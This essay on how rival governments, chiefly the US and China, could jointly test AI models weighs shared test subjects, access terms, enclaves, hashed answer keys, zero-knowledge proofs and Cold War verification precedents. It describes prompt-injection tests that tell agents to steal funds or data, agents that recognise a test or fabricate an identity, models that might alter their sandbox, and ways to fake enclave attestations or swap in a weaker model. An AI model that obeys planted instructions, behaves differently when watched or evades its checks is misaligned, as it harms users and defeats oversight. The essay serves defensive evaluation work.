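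For a first joint test, each government could name one open-weight model from its own country, and both could run the same tasks on the two models in English and Mandarin. That way, neither country's industry would be the only one examined. If their results matched, or they found out why the results differed, each government would have some reason to take the other's later work seriously.

### Which subjects rivals can mark together

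Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could protect their secrets by testing models for false or biased content rather than for hacking skill. But officials from Washington and Beijing would not agree on which answer about Taiwan is unbiased, so a test of bias could easily turn into a dispute over history and politics.

The allies had smaller disagreements of this kind. Seah and colleagues mention borderline questions, such as whether it is always unsafe for an agent to unblock a website or to send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. In China, where the government blocks many foreign sites, the question about websites would be political. Differences in law can also cause problems. Canadian reviewers in the February exercise noticed that a prompt meant to test respect for copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada.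 So even a subject that reveals no secrets is suitable only if both governments agree on what a good answer looks like.

Hijacked agents are a promising subject by this standard. In the July exercise, testers gave an agent an ordinary task that required it to read a file or a web page. The text contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to someone else. A safe agent ignores the instruction. Both governments presumably want agents to protect users from theft, and testers can check the record to see whether the agent tried to make the transfer. The tools were all simulated, so an agent that obeyed could not send real money. Simulation also removes most of the danger of an accident like the one at Hugging Face.

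Such a test can still mislead. Seah and colleagues found that some agents copied the hidden instruction as text without treating it as an instruction. Agents also failed for technical reasons in about 30% of the harmless English tasks. An agent that never reaches the transfer looks safe only because it is incompetent. Testers should count such failures separately, or a better agent could appear more dangerous because it completes more of its tasks.

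Rivals could use the same tasks to study whether models recognise a test, a subject Matt Sheehan proposed for technical exchanges. In at least seven of the English runs, agents seemed aware that they were in a simulation. One made up an identity for a social security application, then described the work as an exercise and advised the user to use such simulations responsibly. Simulated tools that behaved unlike real ones caused part of the problem, so the two countries could usefully compare ways of making the tools more realistic.

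A test of this kind can expose weak points in products that people use, so rivals should restrict it to published types of attack. For more sensitive subjects, they can follow the example of the network, whose members tested hacking mostly with public exercises on open-weight models and left chemical and biological weapons out of the joint exercises. If rivals want to cover those weapons, it is safer to run separate tests under an agreed protocol.

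### Query access to a closed model on sale

Chinese testers can study most of the strongest American models only by querying them. A company could give them a fixed number of accounts and queries for the version it sells to customers, with the usual safeguards on. Both sides would reveal fairly little if the questions were public and the answers short.

The July exercise included a closed model, and the published results do not identify it or its developer. Anonymity may make companies more willing to take part, since competitors cannot use a poor result in their advertising. But it also prevents readers from repeating the test or checking whether the developer has fixed any problem it found. Rival states could tell each other's testers the model's name and withhold it from the public.

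Query access can build more trust than a test of an open-weight model because the result concerns a product in wide use. That trust is limited because the company controls what the testers see and could give their accounts a more cautious version of the model. Query access makes sense once the two teams have shown that they can reproduce each other's results, and for questions that cannot be answered by testing weaker open-weight models. One such question is whether a leading American model gives worse safety advice in Chinese than in English.

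A government can also cut off access for reasons unrelated to the test. Testers can prepare for this by running the tasks in random order. If access ends after 120 of 200 tasks, they will still have a fair sample of the whole test, whereas testing one subject at a time might leave them with no results for the last two subjects.

### Access before release

Britain and the United States have tested models together before release. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) covers an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. The institutes examined its biological, hacking and software skills and its safeguards, and published their findings in November. A joint report on OpenAI's o1 followed in December.

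The first of these tests was only loosely joint. The institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" of Claude, and for biology MLex mentions only American results. This let them divide the work and compare findings without combining all their questions. If two close allies with a long history of sharing intelligence began this way, rivals should not expect to start with a more integrated test.

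Early access gives a government time to ask the company to fix a dangerous ability or delay the release. But early joint testing of a closed American model would show China the outputs and ability levels that companies most want to protect. No joint test seems likely to justify that at present. The American institute could instead test the model alone and tell China only whether it passed an agreed threshold.

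If a company is about to publish a model's weights, early access gives the visitors only a short head start, because everyone will soon be able to study the model. Testing before release is also more beneficial than for a closed model, because the company cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. During the test, the company could keep the weights on its own computers and let the visitors send queries. The one real risk is that the company decides not to publish because of the results, in which case the visitors would have seen a model that remained secret.

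### Testing a rival's models without asking

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, running the Chinese models from downloaded weights. It reported that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions.

A government that works alone keeps its test questions secret and can choose any subject, including ones that involve classified knowledge. It can also start testing the day a model's weights are released. But the other state has no part in the design and little reason to accept the result. The DeepSeek study also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, and the American commerce secretary used its findings to argue against relying on foreign AI. Chinese officials could reasonably see the study as part of a trade dispute, even if every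 measurement was correct.

Chinese institutes also test American models, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has included some in its risk reports. It can download American open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, but it can study the leading closed models only as a customer would. American testers can download most of the leading Chinese models.

This advantage has grown as Chinese models have improved. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, compared with about 15% earlier in the year. A single percentage can hide larger gaps in particular subjects. But if the 3% figure is roughly right, the United States can already examine models close to the best in the world without asking anyone.

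The United States still cannot test Chinese models before their weights come out, when a warning would be most useful. It also cannot count on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models. If they stopped, American testers would face the same restrictions that Chinese testers face now, and Washington would have more reason to agree to joint tests.

A fair exchange need not give both sides the same kind of access. A Chinese company could let American experts query a model shortly before publishing its weights, and an American company could give Chinese experts a limited number of queries to a model already on sale. China would get authorised access to a leading closed model, and the United States could raise any problem it found before thousands of people had downloaded the weights.

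## Running the test without handing over the model or the questions

Testers who query a closed model reveal their questions to its owner, and an owner who hands over the weights gives away the model. Rivals therefore need a way to run the test that hides the questions from the owner and the weights from the testers. The most practical method so far is the secure enclave, which Google has used for outside tests of a commercial model, but it depends on hardware that a state could tamper with.

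### What each side wants to keep

Suppose the owner has a model with weights W. The testers have n questions, q₁ to qₙ, and a marking rule m that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If f(q, W) is the model's answer to question q, both sides want to know the score

r = [m(q₁, f(q₁, W)) + … + m(qₙ, f(qₙ, W))] / n

Both sides should learn r, but the owner should learn nothing else about the questions or the marking, and the testers should learn nothing else about the weights. Both also want to be sure that the computer actually did this calculation.

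Computer scientists have long studied a simpler version, the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to find out who is richer without revealing how much either has. A model test is harder because the answers are also worth protecting. People who mark the answers leave with samples of the model's output. Software can mark them without anyone reading them, but automatic markers made many mistakes in the allied exercises.

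Even a total score can reveal the correct answers if one side may repeat the test. Suppose the model's owner can submit 100 answers repeatedly and learns only how many are right. It changes one answer and resubmits. If the total falls from 40 to 39, the old answer was right. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, points out this weakness, which applies to any system that reports only totals. The two sides therefore have to agree on the number of runs as well as what each run reports.

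### A host that both sides trust

The simplest solution is for the two sides to send the model weights and the test questions to a third party, which runs the test, reports the score and deletes everything. Both sides have to trust the third party's staff and government, because it sees the weights and the questions. Each side also has to trust its security to keep out the other side's intelligence service, which would find both secrets in one place.

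Bucknall and colleagues discuss a computing cluster for safety research that several states would build and run together, like the particle physics laboratory CERN. The same cluster could also host joint tests, and each country would have its own people on site.

A smaller version is a sealed room that both countries guard, with no outside connection. The owner brings the weights on an encrypted drive, and the testers bring their questions on another. After the run, both sides watch the drives and the computers' memory being shredded. The room would need little equipment. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An Nvidia H100, a common graphics processor (GPU) for running AI models, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the weights, and a few more would provide working space. But American export controls limit where such chips can go,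 so a room in China would need the US government's permission.

A sealed room protects the model's weights better than it protects the questions. A smuggled transmitter sending a million bits per second would need 93 days to send a terabyte of weights, but only four seconds to send a thousand questions of 500 characters each. A visitor could also memorise a few questions, but not a model. The testers should therefore load their questions in encrypted form and keep them off every screen in the room.

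The model runs at its normal speed, and the method sets no limit on its size. Most of the expense comes from negotiating the arrangement, guarding the room and replacing the equipment afterwards.

### How a test runs in an enclave

A secure enclave is meant to remove the need to trust the host. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two organisations can use one. The chip's maker builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages. The maker publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.

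The two sides first agree on the software. One of them starts the enclave, usually on a cloud company's computer, and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege. As each layer of software loads, the computer calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the list of hashes, and this signed list is the attestation.

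A hash alone does not show what the software does, so each side, or someone it trusts, then builds the same software from published code and checks that the hashes match. Each side also sends the enclave a fresh random number to include in the attestation, so that the host cannot replay an old attestation. The attestation also contains a new encryption key, and only this enclave can open files encrypted with it.

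The owner uploads the model's weights to the enclave, and the testers upload their questions. The chip encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key and destroys the key when the enclave shuts down.

The code for running the model or marking the answers may contain secrets too. PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined, lets each side black out parts of its code. A checking program then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Both sides must approve before anything runs.

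The enclave then runs the test, sends the result to the recipients both sides agreed on, and shuts down. If it releases only the score, it works like an information barrier in a nuclear inspection.

### What the enclave trials found

OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic tried this on a small scale in 2024, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The small public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret weights, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's secret questions. The enclave ran on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Loading the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing and approving the code.

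This trial showed that the steps work together, but neither side had anything to lose. The researcher who wrote the test could see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. Rivals would also read each other's code far more suspiciously, so they would probably need much longer than half an hour.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues measured the cost of a larger test in *Attestable Audits* (2025). They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Their enclave, on Amazon's cloud, could not use a GPU, and they had to compress the model to fit it into memory.

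| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Correct answers on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, ordinary processor, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, ordinary processor, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, full model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it needed a larger computer, which roughly doubled the cost. The lack of a GPU raised the cost much more. Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. The paper's summary gives this ratio as 21.7, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Compression probably also lowered the score, a serious drawback when testers want to know the most a model can do.

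Newer enclaves can include a GPU, and Nvidia puts the loss of speed at under 5%. Google ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one, on a single H100, so that others could test it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls this the first double-blind test of a proprietary model of its class. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts about weapons, hacking, self-harm and other dangers, taken from a reserve that the industry consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore.

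According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the trial hid the weights from the evaluators and the prompts and responses from Google. AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the responses, so in this trial the evaluators received the model's outputs. Trask and colleagues report no scores or running times.

They acknowledge three gaps. Google could not rewrite all of its code for running the model using open-source components, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system and get the same hash, because each build included private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation.

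Google therefore owned the model, the cloud and the service that verified the enclave. AVERI had good reason to believe Google would not risk its reputation to steal some prompts. A Chinese institute testing an American model on the same terms would have much less reason to believe this, and an American institute would not accept those terms from a Chinese company.

Model size is another limit. Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and the largest ones need many GPUs working together. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal how a model is built. The Google trial's paper proposes linking many GPUs securely as the next step.

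### When a state holds the machine

In October 2025, academics at Georgia Tech and Purdue, working with a security company, published research called TEE.fail. They built a device for less than $1,000 and used it to recover secret keys from current Intel and AMD server chips, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. Their results contradict the paper on the Google trial, which argues that a host can break an enclave's protection only with help from the chip's maker. They also contradict Schnabl and colleagues' assumption that encrypted memory will stop an attacker with physical access to the machine.

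Someone with such a key can make an ordinary computer pass as an enclave. The other side would see a valid attestation and send its secrets to a machine that the host can read. The same trick undermines enclaves that include an Nvidia GPU.

Intel and AMD replied that they do not design enclaves to withstand attackers with physical access, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. This is reasonable for most customers, because cloud companies guard their buildings and would lose business if they spied on clients. But a state that hosts a test can spend far more than $1,000, take as long as it likes, and order the building's staff to help and keep quiet.

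This kind of computing also requires trust in whoever designs and manufactures the hardware, as the programme page of *AViD Workshop 2026* notes. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so even if a test took place in a neutral country, China would have to believe that Washington had not obtained the companies' keys. The United States would have the same worry about a Chinese chip.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. Rivals could run it once on American hardware and once on Chinese hardware. But one compromised enclave is enough to leak the secrets. If each type of hardware had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that both results were false would be 0.25%, but the chance of a leak would rise from 5% to nearly 10%. Running the test twice therefore makes sense only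 if a false result would do more harm than a leak.

#### Inspecting the hardware together

The alternative is to stop anyone from tampering with the computer that runs the test. Bucknall and colleagues write that hardware for verifying international agreements would have to resist tampering or else need a backup, such as spot checks on chip shipments. Two governments could guard against tampering by buying the computer together and never leaving either side alone with it.

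Suppose one side supplies ten identical servers. The other side picks one at random for the test and takes apart four of the remaining nine. If the supplier has doctored one server, there is a 10% chance that the test uses it. If it has doctored two, there is about an 11% chance that the test uses one and the inspectors miss the other. Doctoring three or more lowers the supplier's chance of success, because the inspectors are more likely to find one. The governments could reduce these odds by buying more servers and dismantling more of them. They should also use machines bought for the purpose, so that nobody has to inspect a working data centre.

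This assumes that taking a server apart reveals any change. Disassembly may not reveal a change inside a chip, and it cannot show whether the maker has kept a copy of the keys. Both sides would also have to guard the chosen server until they destroyed it, because its signing key still works after the test, and anyone who extracted the key could fake an attestation in the next test.

A sealed room and an enclave make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The room's guards keep people from attaching a device to the machine, and the enclave keeps its operators from reading the model or the questions. Rivals would probably need both to test a closed model with secret questions, and one of them would still have to trust the other's chips.

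### Hashed answer keys

Bricman proposes a method that needs far fewer resources but solves a narrower problem. A government may want foreign developers to test their models on a dangerous subject without giving the developers the right answers. The government can publish the questions in plain text and the answers only as hashes.

For example, an expert takes the harmless question "What is the capital of Mongolia?", writes the answer in an agreed form, "ulaanbaatar", and puts the question and answer together through a hash function. Nobody can work backwards from the resulting string of characters to the answer. The model's owner asks the model the question, hashes its answer in the same way and compares the two strings. If they match, the model was right. If the model writes "ulan bator", an older spelling, the strings differ and it fails. The method therefore needs questions with one exact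 answer, such as the standard name of a chemical.

Anyone who can list the possible answers to a question can find the right one by hashing each and checking for a match. A yes-or-no question takes at most two guesses, and the question about Mongolia's capital takes at most about 200. Bricman's defence is a deliberately slow hash function, which takes a processor core about a minute per guess with his suggested settings. One core would then need about a week to go through a list of 10,000 chemical names, but a hundred cores could do it in under two hours.

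A capable model makes guessing even faster. If it gives the right answer once in every 100 attempts, its owner has a 95% chance of finding that answer within 300 attempts. On an ordinary test, the same model would score about 1% and look harmless.

Bricman also describes how experts can check each other's answers without showing them. Each expert hashes an answer to every question, and an auditor keeps only the questions on which the hashes agree. American and Chinese experts could do this too, but each side would learn from a match that the other knew the same thing, and either side could test guesses against the other's hashes.

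The owner still sees every question, and the testers learn only the score the owner chooses to report. The owner can also use the hashes to grade answers automatically, but if each check takes a minute, they are of little use for training a model.

### Proofs that reveal only the score

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a reported score is true. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) built a system in which a model's owner publishes a hash of the weights and runs the model on public questions. For each answer, the owner's computer produces a proof that a model with this hash gave this answer to this question. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. The owner can publish all the answers with their proofs, or add one more proof that covers the marking and reveals only the score.

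The owner has to run the questions, so the method cannot keep them secret from the owner. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a partial remedy in which the owner commits to the model's weights before the auditor picks the test texts. The owner then cannot train that model on the texts but would still see them, so secret questions would work only once.

Proofs can also reveal the model's general design, as those of South and colleagues did. In *NanoZK* (2026), the proof for each part of the model is between 3.2 and 3.7 kilobytes, however large that part is, so the design can't be inferred from the proof's size.

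#### How long a proof takes

The main objection to these proofs used to be that they took far too long. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system called zkLLM that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. It also repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, which assumes a new proof for every token. *Sable* (2026) gives zkLLM's proving time as 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token, or about 0.4 seconds per token for this model. The 803 seconds must therefore have covered about 2,000 tokens. If the owner proves the whole text in one pass after the model has finished writing, the proof takes about 13 minutes instead of 18 days.

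Newer systems are faster. zkLLMPoT took 131 seconds to prove 512 tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters, after roughly half an hour of preparation that the owner does once per model. According to *Sable*, FlashProve keeps the weights hidden and needs 0.56 picoseconds per token on an H100 for each active parameter (some models use only part of their parameters for each token). At that rate, one H100 would take about 16 hours to prove a test in which a model with 100 billion active parameters wrote 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. Sable itself is about as fast on a 32-billion-parameter model but does not yet hide the weights.

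These figures come from different hardware, and the systems do not all prove the same thing. FlashProve's figure is for texts of about 1,000 tokens, and longer texts take more computation per token. On an ordinary processor, the system in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) took almost nine minutes for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a model with less than a billion parameters.

Faster checks exist, but they reveal more about the model. One in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. But each proof contains some of the model's weights, so an owner who answered many checks would gradually give away part of the model.

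A proof shows that the model got its score with the prompts and settings the owner used, but it cannot rule out that better prompts would have produced a higher score. Proofs are therefore best for confirming a claim, such as a company's published score on a public benchmark. An American company could prove such a score to Chinese officials without giving them access to the model.

### Computing on encrypted data

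In principle, the two sides could get the score without showing their secrets to anyone or trusting any chip. With homomorphic encryption, the testers encrypt their questions, the owner's computer runs the model on the encrypted questions, and only the testers can decrypt the answers. With secret sharing, each side splits its secret into random-looking pieces and distributes them among several servers, which calculate with the pieces so that nobody sees more than the final result.

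Secret sharing makes the test much slower. In 2023, researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group and elsewhere reported that PUMA, a secret-sharing system with three servers, took about five minutes to produce one token with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. At that speed, a 200-token answer would take about 17 hours, and 1,000 such answers nearly two years. The GPU in the test by Schnabl and colleagues was about 60,000 times faster with a model of similar size. Later systems may be faster than PUMA, but they would have to close nearly all of this gap to be useful with the strongest models.

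PUMA keeps the model and the questions secret as long as all three servers follow the rules and no two of them combine their pieces of the data. The United States, China and a third country could run one server each, but each rival would worry that the third country was secretly helping the other. Encryption also does not show which model the owner loaded, so the testers would need separate proof of that.

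### Agents that work for hours

These methods work best with written questions that software can mark. They are harder to apply to tests in which an agent spends hours breaking into a simulated network.

A sealed room works best for a test that needs a network. The testers can set up the network inside the room, and an agent that escapes from the test cannot reach a real system because the room is not connected to any.

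The simulated network can run outside the enclave, on the testers' computers, but then the testers receive every command the model sends. Running it inside the enclave gives the two sides much more software to review. Agents also write and run their own programs. Nobody can check these in advance against a list of approved functions, so the enclave has to confine them.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make such tests safer, because if a model altered its harness or sandbox, the hash would stop matching and the run would halt. This would work only if the enclave kept measuring the software during the run, since a hash taken at loading cannot reveal a later change.

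Speed also matters more for agents. An agent would take about six days to write a million tokens at the speed of Schnabl and colleagues' enclave, compared with about an hour and a half at the speed of their GPU. During a run that takes days, whoever started the enclave may also be tempted to switch it off if the results look bad. The two sides can discourage this by having the enclave release the score so far at fixed times.

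Hashed answers and zero-knowledge proofs help less. In the server task, whoever runs the simulated server already has the hidden string, so hashing it protects nothing. A proof covers the model's calculations but not what the tools did. The testers' server could sign each reply, which would let the owner prove that the model produced its commands in response to those replies. But the records of such runs are long, and long texts take the most computation to prove.

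### Elicitation when nobody may read the outputs

Elicitation is hard to do with these methods, because it usually takes a person who reads the model's answers, sees what went wrong and changes the prompts or tools. If an enclave releases only a score, that person can't see the answers and has to guess what to change.

Testers could first develop their method on an open-weight model, fix every setting, and then run the test once on the closed model in the enclave. This protects the closed model, but the settings may not suit it, so its score may be too low.

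They could also adjust the method using scores alone. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits of information, so 50 rounds reveal no more than 333 bits, about as much as 42 letters of text. Reading a single full answer would reveal far more. But testers who chose their questions carefully could use those 333 bits to learn exactly what they wanted, so the owner should insist on approving each round's subject.

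The two sides could also put a second AI model inside the enclave to read the answers and improve the prompts, so that no person sees them. None of the trials described above did this. The two sides could first try this method on an open-weight model and compare the results with those of human experts.

The owner could instead let a few testers read the answers in a sealed room, without taking any notes out. They would remember some of what they read, but much less than a rival needs to train a model. For a dangerous ability, this may be the only way to get a score that both sides take seriously, but it reveals more than the other methods.

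| Method | What it reveals besides the score | What the two sides must trust | Cost | Largest model tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral host | Weights and questions, to the host | The host, its government and its security | Secure site, normal speed | No limit from the method |
| Sealed room, jointly guarded | Whatever people in the room see and remember | Both sides' guards and searches | Guards, new equipment for each test, normal speed | No limit from the method |
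| Secure enclave | Nothing if only the score leaves; in Google's trial, the answers to the testers | The chip's maker and whoever holds the machine | Under 5% slower with a GPU, by Nvidia's figure; 48 times the price of a GPU without one | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Hashed answer key | Questions, to the owner; answers too if they are easy to guess | The owner's report of the score | About a minute of computing per answer | No limit from the method |
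| Zero-knowledge proof | Questions, to the owner; sometimes the model's general design, to the testers | The mathematics and the proving software | From seconds to minutes per 1,000 tokens on a GPU | At least 13 billion parameters |
| Encrypted computing (PUMA) | Nothing in principle | That no two of the three servers collude | About five minutes per token in 2023 | 7 billion parameters |

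## Making both sides believe the result

A score from a secure enclave or a sealed room is useful only if both governments believe it. But the more a test hides, the less either side can check, which is the transparency–security trade-off again. If testers never see the model or its answers, the owner could supply a weaker model and the testers might not notice. American and Soviet scientists had a similar problem during the Cold War, when they tried to measure weapons that neither country would let the other see.

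### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they did not ratify it for 16 years. Three American presidents held that distant instruments could not show for certain whether a Soviet test had exceeded the limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Washington wanted to use CORRTEX, which measures an explosion from a few metres away. Engineers lower a cable into the ground near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes it. A larger explosion shortens the cable faster. Moscow preferred seismometers, which can record a blast from thousands of kilometres away, but scientists have to correct the readings for the rock the waves pass through.

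The two governments agreed in 1987 to try both methods on real explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment, scientists from both countries measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that each side planned to test both methods at both sites and share the data.

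On the day of the second explosion, the American government declared CORRTEX effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). It was not a neutral judge of its own method, but the treaty's final rules included both methods, and ratification followed in December 1990 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). The leader of the Soviet team in Nevada thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Joint Verification Experiment*).

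The two sides had tested their instruments together before they relied on them. Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as a precedent for AI and expect that rivals would trust a checking method more if they had developed it together. American and Chinese testers who disagreed about a test harness could run both harnesses on the same open-weight models. Any argument would then be about the measurement, and they could settle it without revealing a secret model.

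### What a short measurement gave away

A year later, American scientists got much closer to a Soviet weapon. On 5 July 1989, the Soviet cruiser Slava lay off Yalta with one nuclear-armed cruise missile on board. The Soviet Academy of Sciences and an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, were testing whether radiation detectors could show that a ship carried nuclear warheads. Cochran (2011), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, says his team placed a detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. The Soviet hosts allowed 10 minutes of recording, and a KGB officer stood over the team to enforce the limit. By adding periods for set-up and calibration, the team collected about 24 minutes of data.

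The American detector found the warhead, and so did a helicopter-mounted neutron detector operated by the Soviet navy, from about 70 metres away. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) describes the helicopter system. Two other Soviet instruments missed the warhead, and scientists from both countries agreed that shielding could hide one.

Cochran's team concluded that such a short measurement could not reveal how the warhead worked, but Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California used their library of American warhead designs to look for the parameters that best fitted the Soviet data. Cochran was told that they had identified the general type of weapon. He thinks this did the Soviet Union no harm, and says Chinese scientists may have done the same analysis.

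The American team had asked what someone could learn from the data alone, but Livermore already knew a great deal about warheads. So a government estimating what a joint test will reveal should assume that the other side's best model-builders will study the results. The 24 minutes are also a reason to have software enforce any agreed limit, such as 10,000 queries, and count every query, including those for set-up and calibration.

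### Devices that answer only yes or no

An information barrier is meant to prevent this kind of leak. A detector measures the warhead in full, a computer analyses the data, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that the host must be sure no secrets leak, and the inspector must be sure the light reflects a real measurement.

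These demands conflict. The host wants to keep the device because an inspector who took it home might recover the data, but a host who keeps it can rig it. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues write in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) that engineers have found it difficult to build a version that both sides can trust.

One answer is to make the device simple enough for both sides to check completely. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* describes an information barrier that runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the 1980s. Its processor has only 4,237 transistors, and the program is about 4,000 bytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, so nobody could inspect the hardware that runs a large AI model in the same way. But marking the model's answers can be much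 simpler than producing them, and in the server task described earlier it only requires comparing two strings. Rivals could therefore do the marking on a very simple machine, even though the model itself needs a complicated one.

The designers of a barrier also have to decide what the light means. It can show that an object has an agreed property, such as containing more than a certain mass of plutonium. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such a system from 1996 to 2002. A host who knows the threshold also knows exactly what a fake has to contain. The light can instead show that an object matches a reference warhead. This is harder to fool, but both sides must first accept that the reference is real. An AI evaluation could likewise check a property, such as whether a model solves fewer than one in ten of a set of tasks, or check whether the model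 is the same one the two sides tested last month.

### Comparing warheads without recording their secrets

Even a good information barrier briefly holds the secret data. Glaser, Barak and Goldston looked for a way to compare two warheads without recording that data, and explain the idea with marbles.

Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that both contain the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both.

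Suppose each bag holds 37 marbles and the last two buckets held 812 each. Bob counts 849 in both, so he knows the bags match. But he doesn't know the buckets held 812, so he cannot work out the 37. If one bag held only 30, he would count 842 and 849. Alice could hide this by adding seven marbles to one bucket in advance, but Bob would leave that pair until last only one time in ten.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the trio's article in Nature, applies the same idea to warheads. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and makes tiny bubbles in a set of detectors. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads each detector with just enough bubbles that a real warhead will bring the total to the count the detector would show with nothing in the beam's path.

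Suppose a detector would count 1,200 bubbles with nothing in the way. A real warhead lets through enough neutrons for 500 bubbles, and a fake lets through enough for 600. The host prepares one detector for each object, and the inspector decides which detector goes behind which.

| Detector | Behind the real warhead (adds 500) | Behind the fake (adds 600) |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared for the real warhead (starts at 700) | 1,200 | 1,300 |
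| Prepared for the fake (starts at 600) | 1,100 | 1,200 |

A count of 1,200 varies by chance by about 35 (√1,200), so a difference of 100 would usually stand out. A cheating host escapes detection only if the inspector pairs both detectors with the objects they were made for. The chance of this is 50% in one round, but only about 3% in all five rounds. Slides by Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 95% after the fifth round. If both objects are real, every detector shows about 1,200. Both sides knew this number beforehand, so the inspector learns nothing about the design.

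Philippe and colleagues tested the method on aluminium and steel cubes instead of a warhead, arranging them under a hood with seven detectors behind them. When the second arrangement matched the first, the counts were flat apart from random variation. The detectors clearly revealed a reversed pattern, an added steel cube and a missing steel cube. The evidence was weaker when aluminium replaced a steel cube. Chance alone would produce a result that uneven about once in 77 tries (P = 0.013), so the researchers recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests. The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

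They also worked out the odds for a larger inspection. With ten objects and a 10% chance that a mismatch goes unnoticed, a host who cheats in the best way escapes detection with probability 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/10 = 19%. The inspector would need to repeat the test to lower this probability.

#### What weapons specialists thought of it

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering work on American nuclear weapons, reviewed the protocol. Their paper, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, points out that the protocol shows only that the objects are alike. If the reference is an empty container, the others could all be empty too. Someone has to establish by other means that the reference is a real warhead, and then guard it between inspections.

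They also warn that the method keeps secrets only if the item is genuine and the equipment works. In the example, an inspector who sees a reading of 1,300 learns something about the fake. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the detector shows only its head start of 700, and the inspector can work out that the warhead lets through 500. Repeating a measurement can take hours, so inspectors cannot run hundreds of rounds as a computer can.

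The reviewers most liked that the host has to prepare everything before learning which detector the inspector will use on which object. This requirement does not depend on neutrons or bubbles, and it works just as well for AI.

### Checking which model took the test

The owner of an AI model could supply a weaker model to hide a dangerous ability, or a more cautious one to look safe. This is simple to check if the testers can examine the machine. The owner publishes a fingerprint (hash) of the weights before the test, and the machine then recalculates the fingerprint from the weights it has loaded.

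As with the empty containers, a match does not show that the model is the one the company uses. For an open-weight model, anyone can compare the fingerprint with that of a downloaded copy. For a closed model, the company would have to show that its public service runs the same weights, for example through enclave attestation or a zero-knowledge proof.

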